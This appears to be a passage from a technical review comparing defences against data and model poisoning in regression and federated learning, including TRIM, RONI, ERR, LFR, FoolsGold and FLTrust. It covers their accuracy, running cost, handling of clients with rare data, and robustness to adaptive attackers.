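- RONI's validation sets had 50 points and could contain poison, which the example above shows can turn the test upside down.
- The smallest base set they tried had 25 points. If they drew it from the poisoned data, it had a 0.4% chance of being clean at a rate of 20%. The house-price data also have 275 inputs, so a model fitted to 25 points would have been poor even without an attack.
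- The attack placed points that resemble the clean data and do their harm together, which is the case that suits RONI least.

The last of these is more a finding than an unfairness, because an attacker who knows that the defender uses RONI would choose this kind of attack. But the experiment doesn't show how RONI would have performed with a clean validation set, which a server running ERR or LFR is supposed to have. RONI's own tests don't show this at the same poisoning rates either. The attacks on SpamBayes used 1% of the inbox, so the ranges of rates in the two sets of experiments don't overlap.

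### Wrong guesses about the amount of poison

TRIM's excellent results at poisoning rates of 4% to 20% depend on the defender knowing the rate. The regression example, which has 100 clean points and 25 copies of (4,0), shows what happens when the defender tells TRIM how many points to discard without knowing the rate.

| Points discarded | Poisoned points left | Slope | Mean squared error on clean points |
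|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.652 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.758 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Slightly underestimating the poisoning rate does little harm here, because the error grows roughly with the square of the number of poisoned points left in the data. Overestimating it does no harm, but only because every clean point lies exactly on the line, so those that remain are enough to find it. Real data are noisier, so overestimating may do harm there.

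The proof of Theorem 2 gives a similar asymmetry for the exact solution. If the defender keeps more points than the n clean ones, every possible set contains some poison, so the first step of the proof fails and the guarantee is lost. If the defender keeps k points, with k less than n, at least k − p of them are clean, and their average squared error is at most k/(k − p) times the clean loss. Suppose the true rate is 4% and the defender assumes 20%, the worst case that Wen and colleagues suggest. The error factor rises only from 1.04 to 1.05, but the share of clean points covered by the bound falls from 96% to 79%, and the model may do badly on the rest.

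To measure this effect, Müller and colleagues went beyond the test with guesses from 0% to 10%. They fixed TRIM's guess at 14% and ran it on 26 datasets, each with true amounts of poison between 0% and 10%. They express both the guess and the true amount as ratios of poisoned to clean points, so with a guess of 14%, TRIM discards 12.3% of the training set, even when none of it is poisoned.

Without a defence, 4% poison from the attack they had used on the warfarin data doubled the mean squared error of most models, and the error rose roughly in a straight line as they added more. TRIM with the fixed guess still worked, but less well than their own method, iTrim. The difference was largest when the true amount was well below 14%, and it shrank as the true amount approached the guess. Under a real attack, overestimating the amount of poison is therefore better than having no defence, but it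 makes the model less accurate than a closer estimate would.

iTrim looks for the right guess in the training loss. While poison remains, each increase in the number of discarded points removes some very large residuals, and the loss drops sharply. Once the poison has gone, further increases remove only ordinary points and the loss barely moves. iTrim runs TRIM with a series of guesses, by default six between 0% and 14%, and picks the first guess whose training loss is within 0.001 of the previous one's. Ordinary cross-validation wouldn't work for this purpose, because any validation data drawn from the training set would contain poison as well.

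As printed, iTrim's rule slightly overestimates the poisoning rate. It picks the step at which the loss stops changing, which comes one step after the last of the poison has been removed. It can never pick a rate of zero, so it discards at least 2.7% of the points even when the data is clean.

The threshold also needs more care than Müller and colleagues suggest when they report that any value from 0.0001 to 0.05 works about equally well. With 4% poison and outputs between 0 and 1, the mean squared error can hardly exceed 0.05, so a threshold of 0.05 would stop the search at the first non-zero guess and leave some of the poison in.

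In the warfarin test with 2% poison, the median of the mean absolute errors across seven types of model was 8.51 with iTrim at the recommended threshold, compared with 8.49 on clean data and 11.07 with no defence. Individual models did between 2% better and 3% worse than on clean data. This is stronger evidence for practical use than TRIM's own tests, because the defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, but the attack is cruder. Its poisoned records have values at the wrong end of the range, which produce the sharp drop in loss that iTrim needs. Poison close to the clean data might not.

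### LFR as the compromised share rises

The original test of ERR and LFR compromised 20 of 100 clients throughout, so its results can't show how accuracy or running time changes as the poisoning rate rises. Some of that change can be inferred from how the filters work.

Suppose 100 clients send slopes for the same line. Honest clients send 1.0 and malicious ones send 0.0. The server averages the slopes and uses LFR with c = 20. The losses below are calculated on the same four validation points as before, rather than measured in an experiment.

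| Compromised share | Loss with no filter | Loss with LFR, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 1.05 |

LFR removes all the damage until the share of compromised clients exceeds the server's estimate. The loss then rises quickly, as it does when TRIM's estimate of the poisoning rate is too low.

With the correct c, though, LFR would still work in this example if 60 of the 100 clients were malicious. Leaving out a malicious slope always improves the average on the validation points, so LFR would remove all 60 and keep the 40 honest ones. TRIM can't do this because it has no trusted data and depends on the majority being honest. In Zhang and colleagues' summary of 17 federated defences, FLTrust is the only one without a limit on the number of malicious clients, and it too relies on trusted data. The closest experimental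 support is Zeno's success with 12 faulty workers out of 20, though the attack in that test was simple.

A filter that misjudges updates does more harm as the compromised share grows, because it removes more updates. If LFR removes as many honest updates as there are compromised clients, and no malicious ones, the compromised share rises from 20% to 25%, from 30% to 43%, or from 40% to 67%. Once a third of the clients are compromised, the attacker can control half of the remaining updates if the filter fails completely, and the median and the trimmed mean then no longer protect the model. Union can remove twice as many updates, so this can happen once a quarter of the clients are compromised.

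Some aggregation rules have tighter limits than this. Bulyan combines Krum with a kind of trimmed mean, and the condition Zhang and colleagues list for it allows at most 24 malicious clients out of 100. Twenty malicious clients are within that limit, but if LFR first removed 20 honest updates, the limit for the remaining 80 would be 19, and Bulyan's guarantee would no longer apply.

### Running time on a single machine

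Jagielski and colleagues timed the defences in their regression tests. The averages, in seconds, were:

| Defence | House prices | Warfarin doses |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| RANSAC | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Huber regression | 7.86 | 0.37 |
| RONI | 15.69 | 14.80 |

RONI took about 785 times as long as TRIM on house prices and 740 times as long on warfarin doses, mostly because it has to fit many more models. With 1,400 records, the training set had about 467 clean points, plus about 117 poisoned ones at a rate of 20%. RONI with five trials fits five base models and then five more for each of the 584 points, or about 2,900 in total. If the recorded time includes trying all five sizes of base set, the total is about 14,600.

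TRIM needed at most a few dozen rounds, each with one fit. Wen and colleagues' times imply a similar number. Their figures for Proda work out to 1,000 iterations per second, and at that speed TRIM would complete about 21 rounds in its 0.021 seconds. Dividing 14,600 by 21 gives about 700, close to the measured ratio, though fits on different numbers of points don't take equally long.

The amount of poison affects these counts differently. The table gives the number of fits for RONI with five trials and the number of random groups for Proda, which needs two fits per group.

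| Poisoning rate | RONI fits | Proda groups of 6 points | Proda groups of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,400 | 8 | 83 |
| 10% | 2,600 | 16 | 2,200 |
| 20% | 2,900 | 38 | 807,000 |
| 40% | 3,900 | 241 | 1.4 trillion |

RONI tests every point, poisoned or not, so its running time rises only because the poisoned points make the dataset larger. Proda needs at least one entirely clean group, and these quickly become rare as the poisoning rate rises. TRIM has no formula relating its number of rounds to the poisoning rate, but the number stayed low in the tests up to 20%. Running TRIM from ten starts would take about ten times as long and still be far faster than RONI. iTrim takes longer than TRIM because it runs TRIM six times, with up to 20 fits each. Müller and colleagues report an average of 1.6 minutes per dataset, but this isn't comparable with TRIM's 0.02 seconds because their datasets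 had up to 10,000 points and their models included neural networks.

On SpamBayes, RONI made training about a hundred times slower. For an inbox of 1,000 messages and a calibration set of 50, three base sets require 3,150 retrained filters, each of which must then classify 100 validation messages. That comes to 315,000 classifications. (Barreno and colleagues describe three base sets in their method but five when they discuss its cost, which would raise both numbers by two thirds.)

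Much of this running time comes from the implementation, which Barreno and colleagues had not tried to optimise. SpamBayes learns by counting words, so a defender can add or remove a message by adjusting the counts, without retraining the filter from scratch. Ridge regression also has standard formulas for updating a fit when one point arrives. RONI tests each point independently, so a defender can run the tests in parallel, whereas each round of TRIM needs the result of the previous one. RONI could therefore be much faster than it was in these experiments, but it would still need a validation pass for every point it tests.

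### The cost of ERR and LFR

The difference in speed disappears when the server filters client updates. ERR and LFR both test m clients by leaving each one out, which takes m + 1 aggregations and m + 1 passes through the validation set. With 100 clients and 100 validation examples, each filter makes 101 × 100 = 10,100 predictions per round.

The server can calculate both the error rate and the loss from the classifier's output for each example, so once it has run LFR it can produce ERR's ranking with little extra computation, and Union takes little more computation than either. The number of predictions doesn't depend on c or on how many clients are actually compromised, even if none are.

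A fair comparison may slightly favour LFR over ERR. A server that used 10,000 validation examples to reduce ties in ERR's ranking would need 1.01 million predictions per round, whereas LFR can work with the original 100 examples.

The time aggregation takes depends on the rule. For the mean, the server can compute the total once and subtract each update from it in turn, so 100 leave-one-out models require only 100 subtractions. Krum is slower because it compares every pair of updates. Zhang and colleagues give its running time as proportional to the number of parameters times the square of the number of clients. Rerunning it in full for each client left out would take about 100 times as long, but the server can calculate the 4,950 distances between 100 updates once and reuse them, because leaving out a client doesn't change the distances between the others.

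In a simple network that uses each parameter once per prediction, one prediction takes about as much arithmetic as one of those 4,950 distances, so LFR with the mean needs roughly twice as much computation as plain Krum. It would need considerably more in the convolutional networks common in image recognition, which use each parameter many times per prediction. A data centre can handle this with 100 clients per round, but the work in both filters grows with the number of clients, and 1,000 clients would require 100,100 predictions.

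A version of LFR that rescored updates as TRIM rescores points would be slower still. The server would remove the worst update, rescore the rest, and repeat until it had removed c updates. With 100 clients and c = 20, this would take 1,810 leave-one-out models instead of 100, or 181,000 predictions per round. With c = 40, it would take 3,220 models. Unlike ordinary LFR, this version would take longer when the server prepares for more attackers.

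### Do the published reasons for preferring TRIM apply?

The case for TRIM over RONI comes mainly from Jagielski and colleagues, who argue that TRIM is more accurate, faster and better at catching poisoned points that each have a small effect, and that its guarantee doesn't depend on how the data is distributed. Their evidence is for regression on a single machine. Anyone who recommends TRIM for federated learning on these grounds has to show that the advantages still hold there, and most of them do not hold when the defence is applied to client updates instead of data points.

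TRIM is hundreds of times faster than RONI (0.02 seconds against 15.69) because it evaluates all the points with one model per round. LFR tests each client separately, as ERR does, so these times don't show that LFR is faster than ERR. Zhang and colleagues' finding that the trimmed mean needs little computation doesn't apply either, because the trimmed mean is a different method.

The accuracy results don't transfer either. The 71-fold difference comes from an experiment in which RONI's validation data could contain poison and TRIM needed no validation data. ERR and LFR both use the same clean validation set. LFR does better than ERR against one of the two attacks, probably because of its finer score rather than its link to TRIM.

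Jagielski and colleagues also point out that RONI can only identify points with a large effect on the model. The criticism is sound, but it also applies to LFR, which likewise leaves out one update at a time. LFR ranks the clients instead of using a fixed threshold, which helps, but ERR ranks them too.

TRIM's guarantee, Theorem 2, is about the best possible subset of the data, but LFR doesn't search for the best subset of clients. A server that did would get a stronger guarantee than TRIM's. The set of honest clients would be one of the subsets it considered, so the model it chose could do no worse on the validation set than the average of the honest updates, even if most clients were malicious. But with 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, the server would have to check about 5 × 10²⁰ subsets in every round.

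## Unusual honest clients, targeted poisoning and attackers who know the filter

An honest client can lower the global model's validation accuracy just as a malicious one can. *SpectralKrum* (2025) attributes the poor performance of distance-based rules on non-IID data to clients that hold only some of the classes. RONI, ERR and LFR measure performance instead of distance, but they have the same difficulty because a client with rare data pulls the model away from the common cases that dominate most validation sets.

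### A clinic that holds every case of a rare disease

Suppose ten hospitals train a classifier that diagnoses a rare disease from a test score between 0 and 10. The model is a single threshold, and anyone who scores above it gets the diagnosis. Nine hospitals have never had a case, so they each send a threshold of 10, which diagnoses nobody. The tenth is a specialist clinic whose patients all have the disease, so it sends 0, which diagnoses everybody. The mean of the ten thresholds is 9.

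The server's validation set contains 98 healthy people and two sick ones. Both sick people and three of the healthy ones score above 9, and everyone else scores below 8.

| Hospitals included | Threshold | Sick people diagnosed | Healthy people misdiagnosed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 9 | 2 of 2 | 3 | 3 |
| All except the clinic | 10 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All except one ordinary hospital | 8.9 | 2 of 2 | 3 | 3 |

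The error rate falls only when the clinic is left out, so ERR with c = 1 removes the clinic. Overall accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, but the model no longer diagnoses any of the sick people. RONI would make the same comparison by adding the clinic to the other nine hospitals, and would reject the clinic unless the defender's threshold allowed for one extra error.

LFR's result depends on the probabilities behind the diagnoses. Suppose that without the clinic, the model gives everyone a 1% chance of having the disease, for a loss of 0.10. With the clinic, the model gives the five high scorers a 60% chance. If it gives everyone else 5%, the loss falls to 0.09 and LFR would probably keep the clinic, but at 8% the loss rises to 0.12 and LFR would probably remove the clinic. With no sick people in the validation set, the clinic could only do harm, and both filters would remove it.

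TRIM does no better when the same data is held in one place. If 98 healthy people are coded as 0 and two sick people as 1, and TRIM is set to keep 98 of the 100 points, a model that predicts 0 for everyone fits all the healthy people perfectly. The exact solution is therefore to discard both sick people. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum would also return a threshold of 10.

A malicious client that wanted to cause false diagnoses could also send 0. Its update would then be identical to the clinic's, so the server could not use the update to distinguish between them.

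### The FoolsGold test of RONI

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, tested RONI on updates from clients with very unusual data. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding the images of a single digit. Another five clients were *sybils*, identities controlled by one attacker, and held images of 1s labelled as 7s.

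The server had a validation set of 10,000 images with all ten digits equally represented. For 3,000 rounds, the researchers scored each client's update by how it alone changed the model's performance on this set. A score below zero meant rejection. They then added up each client's scores.

Fourteen of the fifteen clients, all but the honest one with the 1s, scored below zero in every round. RONI therefore flagged all five malicious clients but also nine of the ten honest ones, and the summed scores didn't separate the two groups. A server that acted on these scores would have trained its digit classifier only on 1s.

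An update from a client that has only 4s makes the model more likely to classify any image as a 4, which lowers accuracy on the other nine digits. The client with the 1s was probably an exception because the attack had already damaged the model's performance on 1s, so its updates improved accuracy more than they reduced it. Fung and colleagues add that even an honest update can move the model in the wrong direction in a given round, since each client trains on a small random batch of its images.

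This is good evidence against scoring updates one at a time when clients have very different data. It is weaker evidence against ERR and LFR, which Fang and colleagues proposed a year later, because they compare averages with and without each client's update. Leaving out the only client with 4s would make the average worse at recognising 4s, which would count in that client's favour. One digit per client is also about as extreme as non-IID data can be.

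### Why targeted attacks can pass

In the same study, a targeted attack did little damage beyond the digit it targeted. Without an attack, the classifier recognised 96.5% of 1s and 90.2% of the other digits. With two malicious clients, it recognised none of the 1s and labelled 96.2% of them as 7s, but its accuracy on the other digits fell only to 88.8%. Fung and colleagues conclude that, depending on RONI's threshold, the defence could miss such an attack.

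If the server tests the global model, it can still easily notice that the model no longer recognises one of the digits. These figures imply that overall accuracy would fall from about 91% to 80% on a validation set with equal numbers of each digit. The server could also count errors for each digit separately, as the 2010 version of RONI did for spam and legitimate mail. However, in this experiment separate counts would also flag honest clients, because a client that has only 4s makes the model worse at recognising 1s even if it is honest.

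Backdoors are harder to detect because ordinary validation data don't contain the trigger. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, averaged over all the defences, accuracy on non-IID MNIST was 94.1% under a backdoor attack called BadNets and 93.7% without an attack, yet 89.8% of test images with the trigger received the attacker's label. If a client trains on honest images as well as images with the trigger, its update may even improve the model on the validation set, and ERR and LFR are then unlikely to remove it.

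ITLM, the version of TRIM for neural networks, removed a backdoor in the tests described earlier, but it ranked individual training images. LFR has only the finished update, which combines the effects of honest and poisoned images.

A defence can also improve accuracy while making a targeted attack more successful, so an operator who checks only accuracy can be misled. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) reports a test on non-IID images of clothing. Plain averaging reached 87.2% accuracy, and the attack succeeded on 18.4% of the crafted inputs. FLTrust raised accuracy to 88.5%, but the attack's success rate rose to 49.5%. With Krum, the attack's success rate was 99.5%.

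That paper proposes remote attestation, in which a device proves that it is running the expected software, and reports that no targeted attack succeeded against this defence. Fung and colleagues had already pointed out that, even with trusted hardware, unaltered software will still train on poisoned data.

### Validation data that cover rare classes

The simplest way to fix the clinic's problem is to put more sick people in the validation set. If the set contains 50 healthy and 50 sick people with the same pattern of scores, the model makes one or two errors when the clinic is included and 50 when it is left out. ERR then gives the clinic the best score of the ten.

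This works because ERR compares averages. If each model were tested separately on the same balanced set, the clinic's model would misdiagnose all 50 healthy people and each of the others would miss all 50 sick ones, so every model would have the same error rate. RONI rejected almost every client in the FoolsGold test, even though the validation data there was also balanced.

*FedGreed*, one of the two loss-based methods from 2025 described earlier, combines the two approaches. The server ranks the client models by their separate losses, starts with the best one, and adds the others in order until an addition fails to lower the loss of the average. The model from a client with rare data tends to have a high loss by itself, so it comes late in the order and the server may stop before trying it. The result is guaranteed to be at least as good on the server's data as the best single client model,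 but this doesn't protect a class that those data lack.

To cover the rare classes, the server must also know what they are and obtain correctly labelled examples. Tian, Zhang and colleagues, in *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider this infeasible in federated learning. They describe an alternative in which clients evaluate the updates on their own data and report the results. A clinic could then report how well an update works for its own patients, but the approach doubles the amount of communication, and malicious clients can send false reports.

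In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) tested what a server can do with poor data. For CIFAR-10, they gave it 900 images from a different collection that had no frogs, one of the ten classes. The server scores each update by how much it is expected to lower the loss on these images, with a penalty for large updates as in Zeno. It estimates this from the slope of the loss at the current model, so it needs less computation than LFR because it doesn't have to run every client's model on the validation data.

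They report large improvements in accuracy on non-IID data, in some cases with more than half of the clients malicious. But besides filtering updates, the server trains on its own images, limits the size of updates, and combines those that pass the filter using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all those updates. So the improvement doesn't show that a loss-based filter would work as well alone.

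Mai and colleagues also explain that the filter is hard to tune because the right threshold depends on how much the clients' data differ, which the server doesn't know. They therefore remove a fixed fraction of the updates, such as half. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, removing half discards at least 30 of the 80 honest clients' updates, even when the ranking is perfect. An honest client with mostly frog images would probably be among those discarded, because the server has no images on which its update could help.

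### Client history and similarity between clients

Fung and colleagues' own defence, FoolsGold, needs no validation data. It relies on the idea that sybils working towards the same goal send more similar updates than honest clients with different data do. The server does the following:

1. Add up each client's updates over all rounds so far, so that random variation between rounds partly cancels out.
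2. Measure the angle between each pair of totals by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.
3. Find each client's highest similarity to any other client, with an allowance for honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.
4. Give less weight to clients with a high similarity, and rescale the weights so that the most distinctive client counts in full.

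Suppose the most distinctive client's highest similarity to any other client is 0.1. With the standard setting, and ignoring the allowance in step 3, two sybils with a similarity of 0.98 get no weight. An honest client whose highest similarity is 0.5 keeps 72% of its weight, but one at 0.7 loses all of it.

FoolsGold therefore protects unusual clients by reducing the weight of ordinary ones. In the hospital example, the nine ordinary hospitals send identical updates, so they would lose all their weight. The global model would then be updated only from the clinic and would diagnose everybody.

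FoolsGold blocked an attack by 990 sybils on MNIST when there were ten honest clients, each holding images of one digit. It also kept the success rate of five sybils below 1% on two image datasets, whether or not the clients' data overlapped. But it can't identify an attacker who uses only one client, because the attacker has no second client to compare it with. In one backdoor test with a single attacker, the attack failed but accuracy fell below 80%, because FoolsGold penalised an honest client and the model became bad at recognising 7s. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a defence against small numbers of attackers.

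The method assumes that at least one honest client has data for each class. It also assumes that the server can examine individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. To use a client's history, the server must also recognise that client from one round to the next.

Other methods look for clients whose behaviour is inconsistent over time. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, suggests one of them, FLDetector, against backdoors when the data are IID. For non-IID data, it advises filtering more cautiously and using representative validation data. The caution makes sense because a client that trains on the same poisoned data every round can behave consistently. Mai and colleagues likewise warn that consistency checks may not work against data poisoning, especially with non-IID data.

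### How FLTrust weights updates

In each round of FLTrust, the server trains on its small clean dataset to get a reference update. It then gives each client a trust score equal to the cosine similarity between the client's update and the reference, or zero if the similarity is negative. The server rescales every client's update to the length of the reference, so a client can't gain influence by sending a huge update, and then averages the rescaled updates using the trust scores as weights.

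In FLTrust, a client whose update is at 60 degrees to the reference has a trust score of 0.5, and at 90 degrees or more the score is zero. An honest client with rare data can therefore still lose some or all of its influence. But FLTrust doesn't have to remove a fixed number of clients, and a moderately unusual client contributes.

The main assumption is that the clean data give roughly the right update direction for the honest clients as a whole. If the clean data lack a class, updates that help the model learn that class may get little weight.

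### Where the filters stand in current benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, covering 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset and training method. The table shows some of their MNIST results for training where clients send a single gradient per round. Accuracy is averaged over the model poisoning attacks, and the last column is the average success rate of the targeted attacks. DnC looks for outliers along the direction in which the updates vary most. FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds noise.

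| Defence | Accuracy, IID data | Accuracy, non-IID data | Success of targeted attacks, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.2% | 47.0% | 62.5% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 39.0% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 39.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 58.4% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 59.6% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 30.3% |
| FoolsGold | 85.1% | 81.1% | 21.7% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 20.4% |

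Non-IID data hurt every defence, but they hurt FLTrust and FoolsGold much less than the rest. FoolsGold's results are less reliable than they look here. Under targeted attacks its ordinary accuracy was only 62.4%, compared with 89.5% for FLTrust, and under model poisoning FoolsGold's accuracy fell to 41.5% when clients trained for several steps before sending an update. Zhang and colleagues attribute FLTrust's success partly to clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which a real server may not have.

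TRIM, RONI, ERR and LFR are missing from this benchmark and from the comparisons in *FedGreed*, the remote attestation paper and *FedIDM* (2026), which tests defences on non-IID data with 250 clients. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves them out, and it discusses Zeno but doesn't test it. Claims about how the four rules compare with current defences are therefore extrapolated from older experiments.

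The closest recent evidence for loss-based filtering comes from newer related methods. *FedGreed* reports better results than the mean, median, trimmed mean, Krum and a variant of Krum in most of its tests, on strongly non-IID data and with up to 80% of clients malicious. The attacks used wrong labels and random noise, and the comparison didn't include FLTrust. The results therefore support using trusted data, but they don't show whether a server should use that data to measure the loss or the direction of client updates.

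### When the attacker knows the defence

An attacker who knows the filter can look for harmful updates that it will accept. Having to pass the filter usually reduces the damage each update does, because the most harmful changes are also the easiest to detect. A filter is therefore best judged by how much damage an attack can still do after adapting to it.

The tests in *EnCAgg* show how much one defence's results can vary with the attack. Two of the attacks, LIE and Min-Max, keep malicious updates statistically close to honest ones. FLTrust had an accuracy of 80.6% on CIFAR-10 without an attack.

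| Attack on FLTrust | Accuracy with 10% of clients malicious | Accuracy with 60% of clients malicious |
|---|---|---|
| UA-FedRec | 80.1% | 79.4% |
| LIE | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| Min-Max | 53.4% | 19.0% |

These results are much worse than FLTrust's performance in the 2025 benchmark. Attack tuning may partly explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that LIE did little damage on CIFAR-10 with its standard settings and suggest that it needs manual adjustment. A defence may therefore do well in a benchmark because the attack was badly tuned.

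EnCAgg reduces updates to two dimensions, groups them, and uses a few clients known to be honest to identify the honest group. Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed an attack specifically against EnCAgg, in which the attacker knows the aggregation rule and the honest clients' updates. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% of clients malicious and 94.7% with 60% malicious. In the same test with 60% malicious, FLTrust's accuracy was 76.1% and Krum's was 69.7%.

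The comparison between defences is less informative than it appears, because the attack targeted only EnCAgg. FLTrust's accuracy might have fallen further under an attack designed against it. EnCAgg's designers also devised the attack themselves, and someone else might find a stronger one.

The experiments on ERR and LFR have a similar weakness. Fang and colleagues aimed their attacks at the aggregation rules and did not try to get past the filters. LFR restored the error rate to its normal level in some cases, but those results don't show how it would perform against an attacker who expected it.
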